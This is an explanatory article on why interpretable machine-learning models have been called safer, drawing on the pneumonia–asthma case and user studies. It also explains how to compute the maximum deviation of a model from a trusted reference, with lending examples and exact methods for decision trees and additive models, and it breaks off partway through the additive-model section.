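# Interpretability and safety in supervised learning: bounding how far a model can deviate from a trusted reference

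## Why interpretable models have been called safer

Supervised learning is the part of machine learning in which a program builds a predictive model from examples with known answers. For example, a bank can supply records of past loans, including who repaid, and get a function that estimates a new applicant's probability of repayment from their details. Some of these models are interpretable, meaning that a person can read and follow their structure, such as a short list of if-then rules. Others, usually called black boxes, consist of thousands or millions of numbers that mean little individually.

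Since the early 2010s, several researchers have argued that interpretable models are safer because a person can read one, find a fault and remove it before it harms anyone. The argument stayed qualitative for years, until *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) gave it a mathematical form. The paper examines how far a model's output can deviate from that of a trusted model, over every input it could receive. Both the older argument and the mathematics depend on the type of model and on the difference between a small average error and a tolerable worst case.

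### The main kinds of model

The inputs to a model are called features, such as a patient's age, heart rate, or whether the patient has asthma. A decision tree is a flowchart over these features. Each branching point tests a single feature (age above 65?), and each path ends in a leaf with a fixed output. If the tree has a dozen leaves, anyone can trace how it reached a prediction. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that larger trees generally predict better than small ones, especially on complex tasks. But nobody will read all of a tree with five thousand leaves, even though every test in it is visible.

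An additive model works out a separate score for each feature and adds the scores up:

g(expected output) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here x₁ to x_d are the features, β₀ is a baseline, and g is a link function, which converts between the output's own scale (a probability, for example) and the scale of the sum. If every f is a straight line, the result is a linear or logistic regression. If the f's can curve, a reader inspects them as plots, one per feature, with heat maps for any terms that combine two features. An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) warns that several additive models can predict about equally well and still have plots that look quite different.

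A tree ensemble combines many trees, often hundreds. A random forest averages their outputs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes boosted ensembles, in which training adds trees in sequence to correct the errors of earlier ones, and the prediction is the sum of all the trees. A person can read any single tree, but the sum is harder to read because its value at a given input depends on a leaf from every tree.

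A neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, and passes the results to another layer that does the same, sometimes many times over. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes a 2005 complaint that a network's behaviour lies "scattered across its weights and links". People who want reasons for the predictions of a network or ensemble usually turn to a post hoc explanation, a separate and simpler account of those predictions that another program produces after training.

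### Average error and the worst case

Developers normally train a model to minimize its average loss, where the loss measures the gap between a prediction and the true answer, such as the squared difference. They then check the average again on examples they held back. This works well for most purposes, but an average can hide almost any error that is rare enough. Suppose a model's risk estimates are off by 1 percentage point for 999,990 patients in a million and by 90 points for the other ten. The average error is about 1.0009 points, and a test on a few thousand patients would most likely include none of the ten.

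The worst case is the largest error on any possible input, however unlikely. Sampling more data cannot guarantee finding it, since the input that causes it may never appear in the sample. Testing every input is also impractical, because 46 yes-or-no features allow 2⁴⁶ possible records, about 70 trillion, and features such as age or temperature have far more than two values. A guarantee therefore has to come from reasoning about the model's structure.

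This is easy for some structures and may be NP-hard for others. A problem is NP-hard if a fast general method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check, including a huge range of scheduling, routing and packing problems. Nobody has found such a method, and most specialists doubt that one exists. The known exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, although many individual cases are manageable. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming* (Varshney, 2022) gives a related example: finding the compact set of decision rules that best fits a data set is NP-hard. A short rule list can therefore be easy to examine even if it was very hard to find.

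### Safety as an engineer understands it

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) tried to identify the settings where a bad worst case matters more, using a definition of safety from engineering. Under this definition, a harm is an unwanted outcome whose severity passes some threshold, so a botched surgical movement counts but a badly chosen advertisement doesn't. Risk is the expected severity of outcomes whose probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty applies when the probabilities are unknown because people lack knowledge that they could in principle obtain. Making a system safe means reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty, which includes guarding against unexpected harms as well as expected ones.

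Ordinary training addresses risk but not uncertainty. The examples may come from a different population than the one the model will serve. Even if they come from the right one, some regions of possible inputs may contain no examples, and the model's output there depends on the form the designer chose for it. Varshney and Alemzadeh illustrate this with an IBM project to predict which employees would resign within six months. In their example, the model still produces a prediction for an employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without a promotion, even though the data include nobody similar.

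Varshney and Alemzadeh drew their remedies from a 2008 article by Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson, which sorted safety measures from many engineering fields into four groups. Safety margins make a structure stronger than its expected load requires. Safe-fail devices, like the dead man's switch on a train, keep a system harmless when it breaks. Procedural safeguards include audits, training and warning signs. Inherently safe design removes the hazard altogether, and the standard example is filling an airship with helium, which does not burn, instead of hydrogen. Varshney and Alemzadeh count interpretable models as inherently safe design, along with models that use only features causally linked to the outcome.

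The comparison with a helium airship slightly overstates the safety of interpretable models. A helium airship contains no hydrogen, whether or not anyone inspects it. An interpretable model may still contain bad patterns, and its design only gives people the chance to find and remove them.

### The argument and its sources

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case for interpretable models runs like this:

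1. Training data contain patterns that improve predictions on past cases and would do harm, or simply cease to hold, once the model is in use.
2. A person who reads an interpretable model can see these patterns and remove them.
3. A post hoc explanation is a different function from the model that makes the predictions. Where the two disagree, an input with a dangerous output can look harmless to someone who has only the explanation to go by.
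4. Therefore, where errors do serious harm, an interpretable model is safer than a black box with an explanation attached.

An early version of the argument that interpretable models are safer came from automation and control, where engineers have to show that a model behaves correctly for every possible combination of inputs, not just those in their data. By 2013, one proposed solution was to build a classifier from submodels that each used so few features that a domain expert could verify them completely. Most later writers accepted a less demanding standard of inspection.

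In the resignation project, for example, the team insisted on decision trees that it could turn into rules. Reading the rules, it noticed that a few of the strong predictors had to do with contracts. Staff who had joined IBM through an acquisition had agreed to stay for a fixed period, so the pattern was real in the historical data but would not hold in future. The team found this problem without claiming to have verified the whole model. Varshney and Alemzadeh also ruled out interpreting and repairing a complex model after the fact, because the interpretation is not the rule that produces the predictions.

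*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that the need for interpretability arises from incompleteness, meaning that designers cannot write down everything they want. Safety is one of its main cases, because nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. Interpretability is then a fallback that lets a human judge what tests cannot cover. Aircraft collision avoidance systems, by contrast, run without explanations, and people accept them because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and validated the systems in use. On this account, a complete test of the property that matters would remove much of the need for interpretability.

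Rudin (2018) criticizes post hoc explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because it would then be an interpretable model that could replace the original. Every explanation is therefore wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misleads readers the other 10%, and they cannot tell which cases those are. Explanations also make troubleshooting harder, because there are two models to debug.

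Rudin adds that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks the accusation may well be false. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a linear model that includes race can imitate a tool that uses only age and criminal history.

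Rudin's point about 90% agreement is less decisive than it looks. Agreement is an average, and even at 99.9% the same worry would apply to the remaining cases. A safety engineer would want to know how far apart the explanation and the model can get at worst. Rudin's reasoning does not rule out a proof that this distance is small everywhere. Given such a proof, the explanation would still be wrong in places, but the errors would hardly matter.

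### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known example in this debate concerns pneumonia, and Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, set it down in 2015. In the mid-1990s a project across several institutions compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, so a coin flip scores 0.5.)

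Another method in the comparison produced if-then rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Any doctor would find this absurd, but the pattern was real in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a model that had learned this pattern were used to decide admissions, it could have sent home asthmatics who needed hospital care to survive.

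The team reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too. They knew ways to repair a network for asthma, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients. But they rejected the networks because there might be similar patterns that nobody had seen. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could change from negative to positive.

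Test scores would not have exposed the fault. The patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set, so the asthma pattern improved the predictions for them too. The case's strongest support for the argument is that a dangerous error can raise average accuracy and still be immediately obvious to someone with some medical knowledge who reads the model.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the old data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and a user could fix this by deleting the term or redrawing its graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the prediction, probably for the same reason. The odd shape of the heart-rate curve led them to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate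 of zero, a code for "normal" or "not measured".

The readable rules of the 1990s had shown only part of the problem. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the rule system had learned nothing about chest pain or heart disease, and that those patterns appeared only in the additive model. In a set of slides, Caruana (2017) asked what other bad patterns the rules might have missed. Reading a model shows what that model has learned, but a different model trained on the same patients may have learned more.

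The same body of work shows two further limits. The first is that whether a pattern counts as a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired pneumonia model is good for health insurers but not for decisions about treatment. The second limit is size. For a second study, on hospital readmissions, Caruana and colleagues built an additive model with 4,456 terms. Instead of going through them all, they showed the six most important terms for each of three patients.

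### Do people notice faults in models they can read?

In the pneumonia story, the readers were experts, the fault contradicted medical knowledge, and there was no control group. Doshi-Velez and Kim had complained that claims about interpretability rest on "you'll know it when you see it", and called for experiments on people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the most careful test of whether readers catch mistakes. It reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total and hypotheses registered in advance.

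Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear regression. Some saw a model with two features (bathrooms and square footage) and others a model with eight. Half saw the model's coefficients and half saw a black box. The predictions were the same for everyone on almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented. The last two apartments were unusual. One of them, an invented example, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added 350,000 dollars per bathroom, so their predictions for it were far too high.

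In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were much better at guessing its predictions. They followed its good predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did (p = 0.5). On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model less than people who could not. On the other strange apartment, a real one with two bathrooms, the groups departed from the model's prediction by similar amounts, but people who saw the coefficients made worse final estimates. Participants with no model did better on that apartment than those with one.

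| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Correction of the overpriced, made-up apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse with visible coefficients (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to a tenth | Worse with visible coefficients (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants made their own estimates before meeting the model | No significant difference (p = 0.847) |
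| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Worse with visible coefficients if there was no warning (p < 0.001); no significant difference with one |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the effect to information overload. A screen full of coefficients draws people's attention away from the apartment, so they overlook its three bathrooms. The third and fourth experiments fit this explanation, since the harm disappeared when participants first made their own estimate or received a plain warning. Even then, seeing the coefficients did not help them detect errors.

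The headline result damages the safety argument less than it suggests. Reading the model hindered the participants, but they were laypeople on a crowdsourcing site, pricing one apartment after another with one simple kind of model. The safety argument depends on an expert who examines the model before anyone uses it, and the same study contains some evidence that this helps. The researchers found inputs on which their model would fail badly by looking at its coefficients and noticing the excessive weight on bathrooms. They remark that this would have been harder with a black box.

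A model's size matters for ordinary readers, as it did for the readmission model. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 participants the kinds of models that researchers usually consider interpretable. The participants computed outputs by hand and judged how a small change to the input would alter a prediction. Their accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

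Later studies have not settled the matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from a clinical task, the marking of arousals. Transparent assistance beat opaque assistance by an average of 18% in relative F1, a score that penalises both missed events and false alarms. The margin was about 30% in quality control, but the advantage was not significant for counts of arousals. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) starts from the idea that readers may need help, and gives some of its 42 participants a chatbot that explains an explainable boosting machine to them. Neither study tested whether an expert could find a deliberately planted, dangerous fault before deployment, which is the experiment the safety argument most needs.

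### From reading to computing

On this evidence, human inspection is a useful but unreliable safeguard. It works when the model is small, the reader knows the field and the fault looks odd, but afterwards there is no way to know what the reader missed. Wei and colleagues proposed to "automate some of the human inspection". Their method computes the largest difference between the model's output and that of a reference model people already regard as safe, over all the inputs that could conceivably occur. It also returns the input that produces this difference.

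Given a trusted appraisal formula as the reference, the computation would find the apartment whose price differs most between the formula and the apartment model, and nobody would have to notice that three bathrooms are a lot for one bedroom. A person would still have to judge the result because, as Wei and colleagues stress, a large gap may only mean that one model has captured a useful pattern that the other lacks. The reference also has to be chosen carefully, since it may share the model's error. The logistic regression of the 1990s had learned that asthma protects against pneumonia, and anyone who used it as the reference before correcting that weight could have found that it closely agreed with the neural network about asthma.

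## Defining the largest deviation from a reference model

Wei and colleagues call the quantity they compute the maximum deviation. It is the solution of an optimization problem:

maximize D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C

Here f is the model under assessment, and f₀ is the reference model. The certification set C contains every input for which the guarantee should hold. The deviation function D takes the two models' outputs for the same input and returns a non-negative number that measures how far apart they are. The solution consists of the largest value of D and the input or inputs where D reaches it.

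Both models are fixed before the search starts, and only x varies. In robust training, by contrast, a developer adjusts a model's parameters to keep its worst-case loss small. Most work on verifying machine learning considers one model and one input at a time, checking, for example, that a small change to a photograph cannot change the predicted label, whereas Wei and colleagues compare two models over the whole of C. If f₀ is a constant, such as the average prediction, the problem reduces to finding the highest and lowest outputs of f.

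### A lending example

Suppose a lender knows two things about each applicant: a debt ratio between 0 and 60% (the share of income that goes on debt payments) and a yearly income between 0 and 200 thousand dollars. Its loan officers trust a small decision tree, which serves as the reference:

| Applicant | Probability of approval under f₀ |
|---|---|
| Debt ratio above 50% | 0.1 |
| Debt ratio of 50% or less, income below 40 thousand | 0.5 |
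| Debt ratio of 50% or less, income of 40 thousand or more | 0.9 |

The lender is thinking of replacing the tree with a new model f. C is the full rectangle of debt ratios and incomes, and D is the absolute difference between the probabilities the two models give. If the tree gives 0.1 and f gives 0.7 to an applicant with a debt ratio of 55% and an income of 150 thousand, the deviation for that applicant is 0.6. The maximum deviation is the largest such difference in the rectangle. For trees and additive models, exact methods can find it without trying applicants one by one.

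Since f also outputs probabilities, it can deviate from the tree by at most 0.5 for low earners with little debt, where the tree outputs 0.5, and by at most 0.9 for everyone else. A deviation of 0.5 is therefore the maximum for the first group, but only a little over half the maximum for the second.

### Choosing outputs and a deviation function

A classifier usually produces a label, such as "approve" or "refuse", by comparing a score with a cut-off. Wei and colleagues apply D to the scores, because two labels can only be the same or different. With a cut-off of 0.5, probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to different labels, while 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same one. The score can be a probability p or its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If a model chooses among several classes, it has a score for each, and D can add up the deviations across classes.

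When the output is a single number, Wei and colleagues require D to be zero when the outputs are equal and never to shrink as f's output moves further from the reference's output in either direction. Their exact method for additive models relies on both properties. When the reference is also an additive model, they further require D to depend only on the difference between the two outputs. Any increasing function of the absolute difference that starts at zero meets all these conditions.

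D need not be symmetric, that is, give the same value when the two models swap places. For example, a lender that loses more on a bad loan than on a missed good one might weight an excess of f over f₀ five times as heavily as a shortfall. This D still has the required properties, but the search may return a different applicant than it would with a symmetric D.

The scale of the scores can also change which input has the largest deviation. Suppose the reference gives 0.5 and the new model 0.6 on one input, and they give 0.98 and 0.999 on another. The first gap is larger in probabilities (0.1 against 0.019), but the second is far larger in log-odds (about 3.01 against 0.41). Either scale can be reasonable. If the outputs are chances of survival, moving from 0.98 to 0.999 cuts the predicted death rate from 2% to 0.1%, which would matter to a hospital that sends its safest patients home.

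Some models can also abstain and leave a case to a person or a backup system. Wei and colleagues give every abstention a fixed deviation d, between zero and the largest value D can take. Setting d below the value of a typical bad error rewards a model for abstaining when it is uncertain. But a model that abstains on every input would have a maximum deviation of d, so it could pass a test with a tolerance above d. Anyone who uses this rule should also check how often the model abstains.

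### Where a reference model comes from

Many fields have trusted formulas that are older than any machine-learning model. Doctors, for example, use the CHADS₂ score to assess the risk of stroke. Like most medical scoring systems, it multiplies a few features by small whole numbers and adds up the results. Thousands of practitioners have used such scores for decades, and they will want to understand any large disagreement before they accept a replacement. Because these scores are point totals, someone has to convert them to probabilities before using D to compare them with a model's predicted risk, and a poor conversion would itself produce deviations.

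Experts can also approve an interpretable model learned from data. Wei and colleagues give an example from semiconductor manufacturing, where process engineers typically want decision trees for steps such as etching and polishing because they have to explain the process to their superiors when something goes wrong. The engineers let a tree make automated measurement predictions only if its features (pressures, gas flows, temperatures) make sense for that step. This is a fairly weak check, because a tree can use all the right features and still have a bad threshold, or an absurd output in a leaf that few training examples reach.

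A third source is experience. An online retailer that has used the same recommendation model for a long time can compare a new version with it before switching, even if the old model is a tree ensemble that nobody can interpret. The old model's record is good evidence about how it handles common inputs but much weaker evidence about rare ones, which are the main reason to compute a worst case.

For some tasks, no simple reference model covers every situation. Nobody can write down general rules for driving a car, for example, but "stop or turn" is a sensible rule when there is an obstacle ahead. Wei and colleagues suggest comparing a model with a reference only in situations where a simple one exists, to spot-check the model on carefully chosen hard cases.

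### Approved medical devices as references

For medical devices, the reference has legal force. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, in the United States, a manufacturer that changed the model in a device, for instance by retraining it on new data, had to seek a new approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or show "substantial equivalence" to a device the agency had already approved. They proposed using a small maximum deviation from the approved device as evidence of equivalence.

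At the end of that year, Congress also allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, changes that follow it need no new application. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects.

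The FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance details the evidence of similarity that a manufacturer should provide. The manufacturer should compare each modified version with both the original device and the last modified version. It should fix the study design, performance metrics, acceptance criteria and statistical tests in advance, and use test data that represent the intended patients and were not used in training. If a change fails its criteria and the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the change out. In a separate impact assessment, it should weigh the benefits and risks of each change individually and of all the changes together.

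This evidence mostly concerns performance on a sample of patients. Two versions of a device can score equally well on the same sample and still disagree badly about individual patients, because they make mistakes on different patients. The FDA's recommendations on performance evaluation do not include a search over all possible inputs for the largest disagreement. The agency notes, however, that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes, so a manufacturer might be able to offer a maximum deviation as extra evidence.

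The comparison with the original device protects against gradual drift. If each update can move an output by up to 0.03, some outputs could be 0.3 away from where they began after ten updates. U.S. law has a similar protection: a company that wants to show equivalence to a device with a change plan may compare its product only with the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan (U.S. Code, 2022). However, once the FDA clears a modified version in a later application, that version can itself serve as the reference for other devices.

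### Which inputs belong in the certification set

C should contain every input the model might conceivably receive, including very unlikely ones. Wei and colleagues give the example of a patient with a body temperature of 27°C, which is severe hypothermia but still possible. C can also extend well beyond the training data. If a developer trained a model on men and a hospital wants to use it for women, C should include women.

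For data in a table with a moderate number of columns, C can be the entire input space, like the rectangle in the lending example. This works badly for images and other inputs with very many features. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and a search over all of them would probably return a picture that no camera could take. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest starting from known data points x₁ to xₙ and including everything within a distance r of at least one of them:

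C = B(x₁) ∪ B(x₂) ∪ … ∪ B(xₙ), where B(xᵢ) = {x : ‖x − xᵢ‖ₚ ≤ r}

Each B(xᵢ) is called a ball, but its shape depends on p, which determines how distance is measured. With p = 2, distance is the ordinary straight-line distance and the ball is round. With p = ∞, distance is the largest change in any single feature, so the ball is a box. Developers usually rescale the features first so that r is in units of standard deviations.

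In the lending example, suppose the standard deviation is 10 percentage points for debt ratios and $40,000 for incomes. The box with r = 0.5 around an applicant with a debt ratio of 30% and an income of $80,000 covers debt ratios from 25% to 35% and incomes from $60,000 to $100,000. The round ball with the same radius leaves out the box's corners, such as an applicant at 35% and $100,000, who is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 standard deviations from the centre.

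At r = 0, C is just the list of known data points. As r grows, C expands to the whole input space, and the maximum deviation never falls because each larger set contains the smaller ones. Programs commonly store a category, such as the applicant's state, as a row of zeros with a single one, so changing the state changes two entries by 1. Unlike a number, the state therefore has to match the known data point at the centre of a box when r is below 1. At r = 1 every state becomes available at once, so the maximum deviation can jump there purely because of how the data are stored.

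The known points do not need labels, because the search never uses the true answers. Wei and colleagues also suggest computing a separate maximum for each part of C, such as each age group. A single overall maximum reflects only the group with the largest gap, so it would not show whether the two models also disagree badly in other groups.

For some products, even writing down C is hard. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which can accept open-ended requests. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency thinks that testing every conceivable input to such a device is impractical. It is considering an assessment of competence modelled on how clinicians are trained and credentialed. The proposal is not yet even draft guidance.

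### Why likelihood is left out, and what that costs

An input that appears once in the data counts as much in C as one that appears a thousand times. Wei and colleagues chose this deliberately. Harmful outputs often occur because nothing in the data led anyone to expect them, so giving rare inputs little weight would mean neglecting the cases the method is supposed to find. Estimates of likelihood are also least reliable where data are scarce. A developer who has never seen a certain kind of patient cannot tell from the data whether such patients are one in ten thousand or one in ten million.

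Results based on the maximum deviation can be too conservative. Two models may agree closely on every applicant a lender will ever see and still have a large maximum deviation because they differ elsewhere in C. Guarantees that take likelihood into account are less conservative but cover fewer cases.

A worse problem is that C may contain impossible inputs. Boxes and balls are popular because a program can search them quickly, but they cannot express a rule that links two features. If a box allows ages from 18 to 80 and careers from 0 to 60 years, it includes an 18-year-old with 60 years of work experience. Wei and colleagues found a similar problem with a census data set on income, which has separate columns for sex and family role. A box built from these columns includes male wives and female husbands, which the data's definitions rule out. They leave handling such constraints to future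 work.

Adding impossible inputs to C can raise the maximum deviation but never lower it. If the maximum is low, the deviation is therefore low for every real input. A high maximum may occur only at inputs that cannot exist, so someone has to check the input that produced it before drawing any conclusion.

Removing impossible inputs also takes care, because C has to describe the values the model receives, which may differ from the physical facts. In the pneumonia data, for example, most patients' heart rates were coded as zero. An engineer who excluded zero because no living patient has that heart rate would have removed those patients from the guarantee.

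### What the maximum deviation does not mean

Wei and colleagues compute the maximum deviation to evaluate safety, and they think treating it as another score for ranking models would be too simple. One reason is that a better model may deviate a lot from a crude reference. In the lending example, the tree's output for someone who earns 100 thousand falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as the debt ratio passes 50%. Suppose f changes smoothly with debt, and let v be its output at 50%. Then f deviates from the tree by |v − 0.9| at 50% and by almost exactly |v − 0.1| just above it. Whatever v is, at least one of these gaps is 0.4 or more.

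Every smooth model therefore has a maximum deviation of at least 0.4 from this tree, even if it is sensible. The lender may well prefer the smooth model, because an applicant with a debt ratio of 50.1% is hardly a worse risk than one with 49.9%. To decide which output is more reasonable, the lender needs to look at the applicant for whom the deviation is largest, so the location of the maximum is as useful as its size.

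A small value can mislead too. Let s(x) be the output that a perfectly safe model would give, and suppose the maximum deviation, measured as an absolute difference, is ε. Then for every x in C:

|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ |f₀(x) − s(x)| + ε

The new model's error is at most ε larger than the reference's error on the same input. This is a strong guarantee if the reference is nearly always right. But where the reference is wrong, a small deviation means the new model is almost as wrong. If the reference is off by 0.6 for some applicant and ε is 0.02, the new model must be off by at least 0.58 for that applicant.

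Wei and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could exploit this by choosing a reference that hides the faults of the model under assessment. An earlier model trained on the same flawed records would often hide them, even if every step of the calculation were correct. They propose transparent documentation with a guaranteed record of the reference's origin. They also think using more than one reference may help, and a fault would then escape notice only if all the references shared it. Extra references do not help, however, if the developer has left the troublesome inputs out of C or picked a scale on which the worst gaps look small, so an auditor needs to see C and D as well as f₀.

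## Exact answers for decision trees and additive models

For decision trees and additive models, a fairly short calculation gives the exact maximum deviation over all of C. This works because a tree has only as many different outputs as leaves, and a program can search an additive model one feature at a time.

### Two decision trees

Suppose f and f₀ are both decision trees in which each test uses a single feature. The inputs that reach a given leaf then form a box. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple way to compute the boxes for all the leaves in one pass through the tree. The method starts at the top of the tree with a box that allows every value of every feature. At each test, it passes a copy of the box down each branch and tightens one limit in each copy. For example, a test of whether income is below 60 thousand sets an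 upper limit on income in one copy and a lower limit in the other.

Every input lies in exactly one leaf of f and one leaf of f₀. If those leaves have outputs y and y₀, the deviation is D(y, y₀), and it is the same for every other input that lies in both leaves. The program therefore only has to consider pairs of leaves. Let E be the set of pairs, one leaf from each tree, that have at least one input of C in common. Then:

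max over x in C of D(f(x), f₀(x)) = max over pairs (l, m) in E of D(y_l, y₀ₘ)

This is Proposition 1 of Wei and colleagues. Every input in C belongs to some pair in E, so the left side cannot exceed the right. Every pair in E contains a real input with that pair's deviation, so the two sides are equal. If f has L leaves and f₀ has L₀, E contains at most L × L₀ pairs, and the program evaluates D once for each.

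Suppose the lender compares its reference tree with a new model that is also a tree. The new tree gives a probability of approval of 0.45 if income is below 60 thousand. For higher incomes, it gives 0.6 if the debt ratio is above 40% and 0.95 otherwise. The table shows the absolute difference for each pair of leaves, with incomes in thousands of dollars.

| Leaf of the new tree | Reference 0.1: debt above 50% | Reference 0.5: debt up to 50%, income below 40 | Reference 0.9: debt up to 50%, income from 40 |
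|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45: income below 60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.6: income from 60, debt above 40% | **0.50** | No overlap | 0.30 |
| 0.95: income from 60, debt up to 40% | No overlap | No overlap | 0.05 |

Six of the nine pairs overlap. The maximum deviation is 0.5, and it applies to every applicant with a debt ratio above 50% and an income of at least 60 thousand. A program that compared outputs without checking for overlap would pair 0.95 with 0.1 and report 0.85, even though no applicant can have a debt ratio that is both at most 40% and above 50%.

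To check whether two boxes overlap, the program compares them one feature at a time. It takes the higher of the two lower bounds and the lower of the two upper bounds, and the boxes overlap if this leaves some allowed value for every feature. This takes little computation even for trees too large for anyone to read. For example, a tree with 5,000 leaves forms at most 15,000 pairs with the lender's three-leaf reference. Chen and colleagues had already shown that the computation for two trees with up to n leaves each grows at most in proportion to n². Proposition 1 refines this by counting the leaves of each tree separately and leaving out the pairs that do not overlap.

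The argument holds for any form of D because the program only evaluates D on a finite list of output pairs. D can be asymmetric, jump at a threshold, or compare lists of scores for several classes.

The shape of C matters slightly more. If C is a box, it adds one more set of limits to compare. If C is a union of boxes around known data points, a pair of leaves belongs in E when at least one of those boxes overlaps the region the leaves share. Checking boxes two at a time is enough, because Chen and colleagues prove that if every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them have a region in common.

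Round balls do not have this property. For example, suppose a known applicant has a debt ratio of 46% and an income of 48 thousand dollars. With the same standard deviations as before (10 percentage points and 40 thousand dollars), the region where the two trees differ by 0.5 begins 0.4 standard deviations away in debt and 0.3 away in income. A round ball of radius 0.45 reaches both the new tree's 0.6 leaf and the reference's 0.1 leaf, but it misses the region where those leaves overlap, because the nearest point there is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 standard deviations away. The maximum deviation over this ball is 0.45, whereas a box with the same radius would reach the overlap and have a maximum of 0.5.

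The program can get such cases right by intersecting the two leaves and then measuring the distance from the ball's centre to the resulting box. This is quick because the program can find the nearest point of the box one feature at a time. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) reports that checking one tree around one input takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features, for any of the usual distance measures.

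### Rule lists

A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules, ending with a default, in which the first matching rule decides the output. If each rule has a single condition, the list is a lopsided tree with one leaf for each rule and one for the default, so Proposition 1 applies directly.

Many rule lists combine conditions, such as "if the debt ratio is above 40% and the applicant rents, refuse". An input can fail to match this rule in more than one way, so the inputs that reach the next rule may not form a box. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) prove in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* that, for such lists, even deciding whether any input receives a given output is NP-hard. Their proof uses a list in which every rule refuses and only the default approves, so an approved applicant must fail at least one condition of every rule. Any logical formula made of "at least one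 of these must hold" clauses can be written as a list of this form, and deciding whether such a formula can be satisfied is a classic NP-hard problem.

The same construction makes the maximum deviation hard to compute for these lists. Suppose the reference refuses everyone, which counts as 0, and approval counts as 1. The maximum deviation is then 1 if some applicant can reach the default and 0 if nobody can. A short list of this kind may be easier to read than a tree with five thousand leaves, but only the tree guarantees a fast answer. The lists may still be manageable in practice. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used solvers for logical formulas on a closely related task, computing explanations of realistic rule lists, and found the solvers very efficient.

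### An additive model against a tree

Let f be an additive model, written with its baseline folded into one of the one-feature functions:

f(x) = g⁻¹(s(x)), where s(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

The link function g must be increasing and invertible. The usual choices meet this condition: the identity (for a model that predicts an amount), the logarithm, and the log-odds function of a logistic model. The one-feature functions can have any shape.

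If the reference is a tree, its output is a constant y₀ within each leaf. Let S be the part of C inside one leaf, and let M₊ and M₋ be the largest and smallest values of the sum s(x) over S. Proposition 2 of Wei and colleagues says that the largest deviation in S occurs at one of these two extremes:

max over x in S of D(f(x), y₀) = the larger of D(g⁻¹(M₊), y₀) and D(g⁻¹(M₋), y₀)

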